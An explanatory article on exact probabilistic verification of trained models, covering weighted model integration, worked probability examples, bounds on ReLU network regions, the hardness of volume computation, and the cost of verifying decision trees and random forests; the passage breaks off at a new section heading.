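# Exact probabilistic verification of neural networks and tree models: how its cost grows, and which models and properties remain feasible

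## What does exact probabilistic verification compute?

Exact probabilistic verification computes the probability that a trained machine-learning model satisfies a stated property when its inputs follow a stated probability distribution. The result is a single number, such as 0.98 or 4/13, obtained without sampling or approximation error. This is a form of formal verification, the field of computer science that uses mathematical proof instead of testing examples to establish properties of hardware and software. Researchers can compute the probability today for small models, but the task quickly requires too much computation as models grow. In *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024) describe scaling beyond very simple models as an open challenge.

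Most research on verifying learned models concerns yes/no verification, in which the verifier either proves that no input violates the property or produces one that does. The result does not depend on how probable violating inputs are.

### A property that every useful classifier violates

Suppose a lender's model reads one number, a credit score between 0 and 1, and approves the loan when the score is above 0.5. The lender wants the model to be robust, meaning that changing the score by 0.01 or less should never flip the decision. The model fails, since an applicant at 0.505 gets the loan and the same applicant at 0.495 does not. Retraining cannot fix this, because any model that approves some scores and refuses others has a threshold, and some scores lie within 0.01 of it. The model would still fail if the requirement covered only changes of 0.0001 or less.

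A yes/no verifier therefore rejects every useful model here, good or bad, but the probability that the property holds can distinguish between them. Suppose that all scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The property fails only for scores between 0.49 and 0.51, so it holds with probability 0.98. For a badly trained model that switches ten times between approval and refusal, that probability would be only about 0.8.

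Morettin and colleagues make the same point for classifiers in general. A classifier cannot be robust everywhere if any probability, however small, lies close to its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which it switches from one class to another. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) add a practical reason in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*. Designers of a neural network usually claim that it behaves well with high probability. They should expect a network trained on data to fail on some inputs, so they want to know how many.

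Yes/no verification is still needed when an attacker chooses the input, because the attacker will aim for the scores between 0.49 and 0.51, even if those scores are rare in ordinary use. A probability is the right measure when the disturbance comes from noise or from ordinary variation among applicants.

### The task

The verifier starts with a model $f$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $y$. The input distribution, also called the prior, is a probability distribution over inputs that stands for the environment in which the model will run. A precondition selects the inputs of interest and a postcondition states what should then hold of the output. Last comes a threshold $k$ between 0 and 1. The model passes if

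$$P(\text{postcondition} \mid \text{precondition}) \geq k.$$

In the lending example, the precondition is always true because the property covers every applicant. The postcondition is that every score within 0.01 of the applicant's gets the same decision. The one-threshold model passes with $k = 0.95$ and fails with $k = 0.99$. For a property about one group of applicants, the precondition is membership of that group. When the input distribution is unknown, Morettin and colleagues default to a uniform one, so the probability is the share of the input space in which the property holds.

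They also remark that setting $k = 1$ recovers yes/no verification. This is nearly right, but a model can satisfy a property with probability 1 and still have a counterexample that a yes/no verifier would find. The counterexample could be a single point, which has probability zero when inputs are real-valued, or lie in a region that the prior excludes.

Tools in this field return four kinds of answer, and much of the confusion in comparing them comes from mixing these up:

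- An exact probability is one number, equal to the true probability under the stated distribution.
- Guaranteed bounds are an interval, say 0.97 to 0.99, that certainly contains the true probability.
- A statistical estimate is a number with an error margin that holds only with some stated confidence, such as 99%.
- A yes/no answer settles whether any violating input exists.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network is safe. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) derives such bounds even when the input distribution is known only imprecisely. Statistical methods instead estimate the probability by sampling. As *BaB-prob* (2025) describes, they draw inputs from the distribution, run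 them through the network, and report a result with a specified confidence. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) presents a sampling tool, VeriFair, and notes that FairSquare, a competing tool that uses guaranteed bounds, has the stronger guarantee in theory because it never gives a wrong verdict. The paper adds that with the very small error parameters it used, this difference had essentially no effect on VeriFair's output.

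Comparing a probability with $k$ does not always require the exact value, since an interval that lies entirely above $k$ shows that the probability exceeds it. With the exact value, we can also tell how far the model is from passing and compare models that both pass or both fail.

### The models

A decision tree is a series of tests on single input features, such as "is income above 30,000?", with a prediction at the end of each path. Each path corresponds to a box in the input space, and the tree's output is constant inside that box. A random forest combines many such trees, trained on different parts of the data, by averaging their predictions or taking a vote. Its output is constant inside each intersection of one box from every tree, so it divides the input space into many more pieces than any one of its trees does.

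A ReLU network is a neural network built from rectified linear units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive (the unit is on) or zero otherwise (the unit is off). For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, and the inputs that produce that pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat faces and no dents.

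A binarized network is a neural network whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Baluta and colleagues note that such networks need little memory and run fast, which is why engineers have put them on small embedded devices. If the input is $n$ bits drawn uniformly at random, the probability that a property holds is the number of inputs that satisfy it divided by $2^n$, so computing the probability is a counting problem.

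A solver cannot work on a trained model directly. It needs an encoding, a logical formula that is true of exactly those pairs of input and output that the model produces. For a tree the encoding is a nest of if-then-else statements. For a ReLU unit with inputs $x$, weights $w$ and constant $b$, Morettin and colleagues write

$$h = w \cdot x + b, \qquad y = h \text{ if } h > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

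and join the formulas of all the units with "and" to get the network. A forest is the formulas of its trees plus one for the vote. All of these are formulas of linear real arithmetic, which combine true/false variables with linear inequalities over real numbers. Functions that are not piecewise linear do not fit. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that many classifiers apply to their last output, is a common case, and there the verifier can often drop it and state the property in terms of the number that goes into the curve. A network with sigmoids in its inner layers needs an approximation, and then the answer is no longer exact for that network.

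### Weighted model integration

Once the model, the precondition and the postcondition are written as formulas, the verifier measures how much probability satisfies them. In the simplest version, every variable is either true or false. Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020), in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, give the formula "($p$ or not $q$) and ($q$ or not $p$)". A satisfiability solver looks for any assignment that makes the formula true, and here it returns "yes". A model counter counts all such assignments, which logicians call "models" of the formula (unrelated to trained models). It returns 2, because the formula holds when both variables are true and when both are false. There are four possible assignments, so under a uniform distribution the formula has probability 1/2. This task is called model counting, or #SAT. In the weighted version, each assignment has a weight, and the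 solver adds up the weights of the assignments that satisfy the formula.

Belle, Passerini and Van den Broeck, in *Probabilistic Inference in Hybrid Domains by Weighted Model Integration*, extended weighted counting to formulas that also contain real-valued variables. One cannot count real numbers, so within each region an integral takes the place of the count. In the notation of Morettin and colleagues, the weighted model integral of a formula $\Delta$ with weight function $w$ is

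$$WMI(\Delta, w) = \sum_{\mu} \int_{\mu} w_{\mu}(x)\, dx.$$

Here $\mu$ runs over every consistent way of making the true/false variables and the inequalities in $\Delta$ true or false such that $\Delta$ as a whole holds. Each $\mu$ marks out one convex region, and $w_{\mu}$ is the weight function that applies there. The weights need not add up to 1, because the probability of a further statement $\Gamma$ given $\Delta$ is a ratio:

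$$P(\Gamma \mid \Delta) = \frac{WMI(\Gamma \wedge \Delta, w)}{WMI(\Delta, w)}.$$

Their worked example has two real variables, $x$ and $y$, both between 0 and 1, and one true/false variable $A$. The formula requires that if $A$ is true, then $x + y \leq 1$. The weight is a product of two factors. One factor is $x$ where $x + y \leq 1$ and 1 elsewhere; the other is $y$ where $A$ is false and 1 where $A$ is true. Of the four combinations of $A$ with the inequality, the formula rules out the one in which $A$ is true and $x + y$ exceeds 1. These remain:

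| $A$ | $x + y$ | Weight | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | at most 1 | $x$ | 1/6 |
| false | at most 1 | $xy$ | 1/24 |
| false | above 1 | $y$ | 1/3 |

To check the top row, fix $y$ and integrate $x$ from 0 to $1 - y$, which gives $(1 - y)^2/2$. Integrating that over $y$ from 0 to 1 gives 1/6. The three integrals sum to 13/24. Only the top row has $A$ true, so

$$P(A \mid \Delta) = \frac{1/6}{13/24} = \frac{4}{13},$$

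or about 0.31. If $\Delta$ were a precondition together with the encoding of some trained model, and $A$ the postcondition, the model would pass at $k = 0.3$ and fail at $k = 0.5$.

Verifying a real model follows the same steps with many more regions. Morettin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of eight units to predict whether a person earns more than 35,000 dollars a year from weekly hours, years of experience and hourly wage. The data were synthetic, and in one version women received lower hourly wages. The network reached an accuracy of 0.9. An existing exact solver computed several of the network's properties during training and revealed two faults that the accuracy score did not show. On the biased data, the rate at which the network predicted a high income for women fell sharply relative to the rate for men as accuracy rose, although the network never received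 a person's sex as an input. On the unbiased data, predicted income should have risen with each of the three inputs, but for one of them it did not in 20% of the input volume.

### What "exact" is relative to

The answer depends on the prior as much as on the model. If the weights in the worked example are replaced by 1 everywhere, each of the three regions is a triangle of area 1/2, and the probability of $A$ becomes 1/3 instead of 4/13. Both numbers are exact, and a third party can find out which one applies to the world only by observing the world, not by running a solver. *Towards a Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2023), the forerunner of their later paper, explicitly states the assumption that the prior should accurately model the environment.

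A hiring example in *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the verdict can depend on the input distribution, which the paper calls a population model. The program is a small decision tree that hires applicants from the five top-ranked colleges and applicants with enough experience for their college's rank. It never reads an applicant's ethnicity, but the population model places members of a protected minority at colleges ranked five places lower. To pass, the program must hire the minority at more than 0.9 times everyone else's rate, and it fails. Albarghouthi and colleagues made it pass by giving experience five times the weight. Anyone who controlled the population model could have made the original program pass by removing the five-place shift. The two hiring rates would then be equal, because nothing the program reads would depend on ethnicity.

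Even a correct prior may have to be approximated before an exact solver can use it. Most exact solvers need densities made of polynomial pieces, because polynomials are easy to integrate over polytopes, and a normal density is not a polynomial. Belle and colleagues show one approximated by five constant pieces, and more closely by cubic pieces. The result is exact only for the approximation given to the solver. In the main experiments of Morettin and colleagues, the inputs came from normal distributions, but the prior in the computation was a density estimation tree (a decision tree with a probability at the end of each path) that they had fitted to a sample. The probabilities are exact for the tree but approximate for the normal distributions, and the output does not include the error of the fit.

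The encoding also idealizes the model by treating weights and sums as real numbers with unlimited precision. Deployed software stores them in floating point, which has a limited number of digits, and rounds after almost every operation. The formula and the running program can therefore classify an input very close to the decision boundary differently. The effect on a probability is presumably tiny in most cases, but the integral does not bound it. ReLU networks are the most susceptible to rounding errors. A single decision tree only compares stored numbers, and the sums inside a binarized network add only +1s and −1s, so neither operation requires rounding.

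### Where the method came from

Computing probabilities by counting began with ordinary programs. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a program reaches a branch when a whole number $n$ is from 21 to 50, then tests whether $n - 10$ exceeds 30. Ten of the 30 values pass, so if all values are equally likely, the test passes a third of the time. Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser automated this kind of calculation for Java programs in 2012.

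Chistikov, Dimitrova and Majumdar (2014), in *Approximate Counting in SMT and Value Estimation for Probabilistic Programs*, then gave a single definition of a formula's "count" that covers both the discrete and the continuous case. The count is the number of solutions if the variables are true/false, and the volume of the solution set if they are real. Chistikov and colleagues did not expect fast exact algorithms for either case, and built a method that approximates the count within a stated error. Belle and colleagues independently developed weighted model integration and published it in 2015.

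Probabilistic verification was extended to learned models through work on fairness. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) treated a hiring decision tree as a program and expressed its fairness in terms of weighted volumes. In 2017, Albarghouthi and colleagues released FairSquare, which extended this approach to other small learned models. In 2019, Baluta and colleagues applied counting to binarized networks with a tool named NPAQ. Neither tool is exact in the sense used here. FairSquare computes lower and upper bounds that converge to the true value only in the limit, and NPAQ's count is within a chosen factor of the true count with a chosen confidence. The 2023 paper by Morettin and colleagues proposed weighted model integration as a common language for all these models and properties, but reported no experiments. The 2024 paper added a prototype built on an exact solver and tested it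 on ReLU networks and random forests with three input variables.

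## How does the cost grow with the size of the model?

The amount of computation depends on the length of the encoding, the number of regions the solver must integrate over, and the computation needed for each region. These grow at very different rates. The encoding stays short. Solving takes roughly the number of regions times the computation per region, and Morettin and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the whole method to those two factors. The number of regions depends mainly on how many units or tests the model has, and the computation per region depends mainly on how many inputs the model has.

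### The encoding stays short

Encodings of trees and ReLU networks use one logical device, the if-then-else term. The statement $t = \text{ITE}(c;\, e_1;\, e_2)$ abbreviates

$$(c \rightarrow t = e_1) \wedge (\neg c \rightarrow t = e_2),$$

where the arrow means "implies", $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". A ReLU unit's formula joins $h = w \cdot x + b$ to the term $y = \text{ITE}(h > 0;\, h;\, 0)$, which has the same length for every unit. Only the sum $w \cdot x$ varies, with one term per weight.

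For a tree node that tests whether feature $x_j$ is at most $t$, let $F_L$ and $F_R$ be the formulas of the two subtrees below it. The formula of the node is

$$(x_j \leq t \rightarrow F_L) \wedge (\neg(x_j \leq t) \rightarrow F_R),$$

and a leaf is simply $y = c$ for its prediction $c$. Each node adds one test, so the formula grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

A network with three inputs, two hidden layers of eight units and one output has 113 weights and constants: 32 in the first layer, 72 in the second and 9 at the output. One with three inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and one output has 2,273. Its formula is about 20 times as long, but any solver could read either one easily.

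The implications make the problem hard. Each if-then-else gives the solver two cases, and in a network the cases of different units combine, because every unit computes something for every input. In a single tree the cases hardly combine, because an input that goes left at a node never reaches the tests on the right. So a tree with 100 tests has only 101 leaves, each giving one region.

### How many regions can a ReLU network have?

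A network with $N$ ReLU units has at most $2^N$ activation patterns, since each unit is on or off. Many of these patterns cannot occur when the network has few inputs. A first-layer unit switches on or off at the hyperplane $w \cdot x + b = 0$, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. With two inputs, three such lines divide the input space into at most seven regions, so at most seven of the three units' eight on-off patterns can occur.

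To get the general bound, let $R(n, d)$ be the largest number of regions that $n$ hyperplanes can make in $d$ dimensions. When we add the last hyperplane, the other $n - 1$ cut it into at most $R(n-1, d-1)$ pieces, because it is itself a space with one dimension fewer. Each piece splits one existing region in two. Hence

$$R(n, d) = R(n-1, d) + R(n-1, d-1),$$

which is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and the solution is

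$$R(n, d) = \binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}.$$

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) credits this formula to Zaslavsky (1975). A single layer reaches the bound unless its hyperplanes are specially placed, for instance if some are parallel.

Each further layer can multiply the number of regions. Inside one region of the first layer, the on-off pattern is fixed, so that layer's outputs are linear functions of the input. Each unit in the second layer therefore switches along a hyperplane within the region, and the second layer cuts the region into at most $R(n, d)$ parts. For $L$ layers of $n$ units each, with $n$ at least $d$, the network has at most $R(n, d)^L$ regions.

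For the smaller network above, one layer of eight units on three inputs gives $1 + 8 + 28 + 56 = 93$ regions, and two layers give at most $93^2$. For the larger one, one layer gives $1 + 32 + 496 + 4{,}960 = 5{,}489$ regions, and three layers give at most $5{,}489^3$.

| Three inputs, one output | Two layers of 8 | Three layers of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and constants | 113 | 2,273 |
| Activation patterns, $2^N$ | 65,536 | about $7.9 \times 10^{28}$ |
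| Regions, at most | 8,649 | about $1.65 \times 10^{11}$ |

The formula becomes 20 times longer, while the bound on the number of regions increases by a factor of 19 million. A solver processing a thousand regions a second would finish 8,649 regions in nine seconds but would need more than five years for $1.65 \times 10^{11}$.

Serra and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the maximum number of regions, by constructing networks with many regions. For three inputs and three layers of 32 units, their formula gives $11^6 \times 5{,}489$, or about 9.7 billion. Some network of this shape therefore has at least that many regions, and the upper bound is at most 17 times the true maximum.

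The geometric saving depends on having few inputs. The next table keeps the three layers of 32 units and changes only the number of inputs.

| Inputs | Regions per layer, at most | Regions in total, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 35,937 |
| 3 | 5,489 | $1.65 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 5 | 242,825 | $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 10 | about 108 million | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 32 or more | about 4.3 billion | $7.9 \times 10^{28}$ |

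In the bottom row there is no saving. The sum $R(n, d)$ has only $n + 1$ nonzero terms, and once $d$ reaches $n$ it includes all of them and equals $2^n$. Geometrically, when a layer has at least as many inputs as units, one can usually find an input that produces any chosen combination of active and inactive units. Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so this bound helps very little in verifying image classifiers.

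Serra and colleagues prove a somewhat tighter bound, using the fact that units that are off output zero, so later layers receive fewer nonzero inputs. With three inputs, it gives the same numbers as the product for both networks. With eight or more inputs, it lowers the bound for two layers of eight from 65,536 to 39,203, and with 32 or more inputs, it still allows over $10^{28}$ regions for three layers of 32. A narrow early layer makes a larger difference, because a first layer of three units passes on only three numbers, however many pixels the image has.

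A solver may also have to integrate over more regions than the network has. If the prior is made of pieces, as a density estimation tree is, the borders of its boxes can split each of the network's regions. In the worst case, a prior with 50 boxes could multiply the number of integrals by 50.

### How many regions do actual networks have?

There is probably no fast general method for counting a network's regions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that this is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as model counting, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for model counting. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Their proof takes any set of hyperplanes through the origin and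 builds a network with one unit per hyperplane, with the units oriented so that no two regions share a linear function. The network's regions are then the pieces into which the hyperplanes divide the space, and counting those pieces is known to be #P-hard.

When the network has two or more hidden layers, deciding whether it computes anything other than a single linear function is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of regions even to within an exponential factor.

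The number of regions also depends on how a region is defined, and Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use. In their example, a network with two inputs and six units computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$. It has seven activation patterns, but two of them occur only on sets with zero area, which contribute nothing to a probability, leaving five regions to integrate over. Four convex pieces would be enough to describe the function, so a solver that enumerates the activation patterns does slightly more work than necessary.

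Measured and average numbers of regions are often far below the maximum. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports a 2019 result by Hanin and Rolnick that the number of regions along a straight line through the input space, averaged over networks with different weights, grows only linearly with the number of units. A network with three layers of 32 units could have up to 35,937 regions on such a line (the one-input figure in the table above), but the average grows in proportion to the number of units, here 96.

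Serra and colleagues published the first exact region counts for trained networks in 2017. They trained networks with two hidden layers on handwritten digits, ten for each way of dividing 22 units between the layers, and counted the regions with an optimization solver. A network with 22 units has at most about 4.2 million activation patterns. As in the bound, the effect of moving units from one layer to the other depended on which layer shrank. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018), Serra and Ramalingam called exact enumeration prohibitive and switched to estimates from sampled activation patterns.

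*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates the number of regions in networks with two to four layers, averaged over five random seeds. With three layers of 32 units, the average was 796 regions, against an upper bound of 122 million. Depth had little effect on the estimates. At 128 units per layer, going from two layers to four raised the estimate from about 4,400 to about 7,060, while the upper bound grew by a factor of 66 million.

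These numbers are less reassuring than they look. The upper bound in that table grows with width at the rate expected for two inputs, so the counts are probably a poor guide to networks with many inputs. The counts are also estimates. If the method counts only the patterns found at sampled inputs, it misses small regions and can't report more regions than it has samples. The results for the widest networks suggest such a limit. With three layers of 128 units, the average count was 6,136 and the standard deviation across seeds was only 22, compared with 2,910 and 379 at half the width.

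On a typical network with a few inputs, I expect an exact solver to examine far fewer regions than in the worst case. Nobody can guarantee this for a particular network before running the solver.

### What does it cost to integrate over one region?

The encoding has a real-valued variable for every hidden unit, but the inputs determine all of these variables, so the solver can eliminate them and integrate over the inputs alone. Each region is then a polytope with one dimension per input. With a uniform prior, the integral over a region is its volume divided by the volume of the input space.

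Volume is easy to compute in three dimensions and hard in three hundred. A simple case shows why. Suppose a linear classifier has $d$ inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and refuses an applicant when $a \cdot x \leq b$, with all the weights $a_i$ positive. The probability of refusal is the volume of the part of the cube on one side of a flat cut:

$$\frac{1}{d!\, a_1 \cdots a_d} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S|} \max\Big(0,\; b - \sum_{i \in S} a_i\Big)^d.$$

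Here $S$ runs over all subsets of the inputs, one for each corner of the cube. For two inputs and the condition $x_1 + x_2 \leq 1.5$, the four corners contribute $2.25$, $-0.25$, $-0.25$ and $0$. Half their sum is $0.875$, which is correct because the condition cuts a triangle of area $0.125$ off the unit square. Three inputs need eight terms, and a hundred need about $10^{30}$, even though this classifier has no hidden units and refuses applicants in a single convex region.

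A cleverer formula might help in special cases, but probably not in general. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that computing a polytope's volume is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, whether the polytope is described by the inequalities for its facets or by its corners. The permanent is a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs, and computing it is a standard #P-hard problem.

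Their theorem applies directly to neural networks. Take any polytope inside the unit cube, described by $m$ inequalities $a_i \cdot x \leq b_i$, and build a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max(0,\; a_i \cdot x - b_i).$$

The output is zero exactly when $x$ satisfies every inequality. Under a uniform prior on the cube, the probability that $f(x) \leq 0$ is therefore the volume of the polytope, so a fast exact verifier for networks with one hidden layer could also compute this volume quickly. The property holds in only one region, where all the units are off, so reducing the number of regions cannot remove the difficulty of computing the volume. A yes/no verifier avoids this difficulty here because linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any input satisfies all the inequalities.

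These problems are hard only when the number of inputs can grow. The entry *Volume* in an online list of polytope problems, hosted by the Technical University of Darmstadt, describes computing a polytope's volume as #P-hard in general but polynomial for any fixed dimension. With three inputs, each integral therefore takes little computation, and the main difficulty is the number of regions. The form of the prior matters less because, as Morettin and colleagues point out, the computation needed for exact integration grows only polynomially with the degree of the polynomials in the prior.

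Random sampling can approximate the volume of a single region in polynomial time. The Darmstadt entry describes a randomized algorithm by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan whose answer lies within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the true volume with probability at least 3/4. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the input and in $1/\varepsilon$. Shaw, Sarkar and Meel (2025) report in *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* that later work reduced the growth in the dimension $n$ from about $n^{23}$ to about $n^3$, though with large constant factors. Repeating the run raises the confidence in the estimate but never makes it certain.

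Later papers often state these theorems loosely. For example, Morettin and colleagues describe both computing volume exactly and approximating it with guaranteed error bounds as NP-hard. The accurate term for exact computation is #P-hard, a stronger claim, and their 2023 paper uses it.

The classic result on guaranteed approximation applies to algorithms that can learn about a convex body only by submitting points to an oracle. If such an algorithm is deterministic, it needs exponential time to approximate the body's volume, even to within an exponential factor. Lovasz and Simonovits (1993) attribute this result to Bárány and Füredi, who improved on a result by Elekes. *Computing the Volume is Difficult* proves the bound by running the algorithm on a ball, then replacing the ball with a much smaller body spanned by the points the algorithm queried and a few others. The oracle would have given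 the same answers for both bodies, so the algorithm must return the same number for both and is badly wrong about at least one. A verifier is given the inequalities explicitly, so this theorem does not rule out a fast deterministic approximation for verification.

Even with fast volume estimates, the running time still depends on the number of regions, which depends partly on how the solver divides up the solution set. Shaw and colleagues give the example of two squares of area 400 that overlap in an area of 100. Two overlapping pieces describe the shape, but a solver that adds up areas has to cut it into pieces that do not overlap, or it would count the shared area twice and get 800 instead of 700. In one of their benchmark problems, 7 overlapping polytopes became 20,595 separate ones. Their tool, ttc, works with the overlapping pieces and estimates the volume of the union by sampling. It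 solved 1,112 of 1,131 benchmark problems, compared with 145 for the best earlier tool. Finding the pieces still takes exponential time in the worst case.

### When can a solver avoid going through the regions?

A large number of regions does not always mean a slow computation. Suppose that $t$ and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that each $x_i$ must satisfy

$$x_i \leq t/2 \quad \text{or} \quad x_i \geq 1 - t/2.$$

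Every $x_i$ can satisfy its condition in two ways, so there are $2^n$ regions, more than a million for $n = 20$. But once we fix $t$, the conditions are independent and each holds with probability $t$, so all of them hold with probability $t^n$. Integrating over $t$ gives $1/(n+1)$, or 1/21 for $n = 20$. A solver that exploits this independence does not need to list the regions.

Zeng, Morettin and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up Hybrid Probabilistic Inference with Logical and Arithmetic Constraints*, worked out when this trick is available. They draw a graph, the primal graph of the formula, with a point for every variable and a line between any two variables that occur in the same clause. (A clause is one of the "or" statements that the formula joins with "and".) In the example the graph is a star with $t$ at the centre. Exact weighted model integration takes polynomial time if three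 conditions hold:

- The graph is a tree, meaning that it has no loops.
- Its diameter, the longest distance between two variables, stays below a fixed limit as the problem grows.
- The weight functions belong to a family that remains closed under multiplication and integration and is easy to integrate. Polynomials qualify, as do exponentials of linear functions, products of the two, and functions made of such pieces.

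The solver works inwards from the ends of the tree. It integrates out an outer variable, which leaves a function of that variable's neighbour. It then multiplies the functions that reach each node, and continues until one variable remains.

The first two conditions are hard to relax. Zeng, Yan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Hybrid Probabilistic Inference with Logical Constraints* that the problem becomes #P-hard for trees whose diameter grows in proportion to the number of variables, such as a long chain. This surprised them because counting over a chain of true/false variables is easy. The solver then passes on only two numbers at each link, one for true and one for false, but with real-valued variables it passes on a piecewise function whose number of pieces can keep growing along the chain. They also proved #P-hardness for graphs of treewidth two, which are only slightly more complex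 than trees (treewidth one), even when the diameter grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

A neuron with just two inputs already violates the tree condition. Its encoding contains the equation $h = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$, which puts $h$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ in one clause and so links them in a triangle. Substituting $h$ out removes this triangle, but with three inputs the condition $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3 + b > 0$ links the inputs themselves in a triangle, and with 784 inputs it links every pixel to every other. Fixing one input leaves the others linked, so the integral does not split into small factors the way it did in the example. Morettin and colleagues accordingly place the verification of machine-learning models outside the tractable class.

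Some problems outside the class are still easy, although they lack its guarantee. A decision tree that tests income and then age has a clause containing income, age and the prediction, so its primal graph also contains a triangle. But the tree has only as many regions as leaves, and each region is a box whose volume is the product of its side lengths. With a uniform prior, exact verification of a single tree therefore takes little computation for a property such as "the model approves the loan", whatever the primal graph looks like.

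## How far do exact methods get on decision trees and forests?

A single decision tree is the easiest trained model to verify exactly, because it has only one box-shaped region per leaf. The probability that the tree accepts an input is a sum over the accepting leaves:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{\ell \text{ accepts}} P(x \in \text{box}_\ell).$$

When the features are independent, the probability of a box is a product with one factor per feature. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A tree accepts if $x_1 \leq 0.3$, and otherwise accepts only if $x_2 > 0.5$. Its two accepting leaves have probabilities 0.3 and $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, so the tree accepts with probability 0.65.

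The verifier can compute all these products in one walk through the tree, because each test changes only the factor of the feature it tests. This takes a few arithmetic operations per node, so a tree twice as large takes twice as long. A precondition on single features only shrinks the boxes. If the precondition is $x_2 \leq 0.5$, the probability of the first accepting leaf falls to $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ and that of the second falls to 0. Dividing 0.15 by the probability of the precondition, 0.5, gives an acceptance probability of 0.3.

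### Which input distributions keep a single tree cheap?

The sum over leaves stays fast to compute under any prior that makes the probability of a box easy to compute. Independent normal features give such a prior, and they do not require the polynomial approximation that most exact solvers need. The probability of an interval is the difference between two values of the cumulative distribution function, and standard software computes those values to about 15 digits.

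Features in real data usually depend on each other. Morettin and colleagues describe two kinds of prior that allow for this, and both work well with boxes. One is the density estimation tree, which gives each of its boxes a fixed probability, spread evenly within the box. Suppose such a prior puts probability 0.5 on $x_1 \leq 0.5$, 0.4 on the box where $x_1 > 0.5$ and $x_2 \leq 0.5$, and 0.1 on the box where both exceed 0.5. The tree from the example accepts 80% of the first box, none of the second and all of the third, so its acceptance probability falls to $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.5$. A tree with 1,000 leaves and a prior with 50 boxes overlap in at most 50,000 pieces, which a computer handles almost at once.

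The other is the sum-product network, which builds a joint distribution from one-variable distributions by mixing distributions over the same variables in fixed proportions and multiplying distributions over separate variables. For example, a small network can describe a population of two groups whose features are independent within each group. To find the probability of a box, the verifier replaces each one-variable distribution with the probability it gives to the corresponding side of the box, then evaluates the network once. This works because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, and over a box the integral of a product of functions of separate variables is the product of their integrals. The total running time is proportional to the number of leaves times the size of the network.

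If the prior is a general Bayesian network, which describes dependencies between features by a graph, computing the probability of even one box can be #P-hard. The difficulty would then come from the prior, not the tree.

### What changes when there are many trees?

In a forest, the verifier has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Twenty trees with eight leaves each have $8^{20}$ combinations, or about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$. Many of these are empty, meaning that no input reaches all of their leaves. For example, if one tree tests $x_1 \leq 0.3$ and another tests $x_1 \leq 0.6$, no input can go left in the first and right in the second.

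We can bound the number of combinations that actually occur by counting thresholds. A tree with eight leaves has seven tests, so the twenty trees have at most 140 different thresholds. Suppose these are spread as evenly as possible over three features. Then two features have 47 thresholds each, which cut each feature into 48 intervals, and the third has 46, which cut it into 47. Together they divide the input space into $48 \times 48 \times 47 = 108{,}288$ cells. No test changes its result inside a cell, so the forest's output is constant there. The verifier can run the forest on one point from each cell and add up the probabilities of the cells it accepts. With trees of depth three, this takes only about 6.5 million comparisons.

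The next table spreads the same 140 thresholds over more features. The last column assumes a fast program that handles a million cells a second.

| Features | Thresholds per feature | Cells, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 141 | under a millisecond |
| 3 | 46 or 47 | 108,288 | 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 28 | 20.5 million | 21 seconds |
| 10 | 14 | $5.8 \times 10^{11}$ | about a week |
| 20 | 7 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | about 37,000 years |

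With 20 features there are as many cells as combinations of leaves, so enumerating cells no longer reduces the work. In general, $m$ thresholds on $d$ features produce at most $(1 + m/d)^d$ cells. For fixed $d$ this bound is polynomial in $m$, so adding trees to a forest with three features remains feasible.

The problem also stays manageable with few trees. Two trees with 100 leaves each have only 10,000 combinations of leaves, however many features they use. Each combination corresponds to the intersection of two boxes, which is also a box. The exponential growth occurs only with both many trees and many features.

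### Counting votes is already hard

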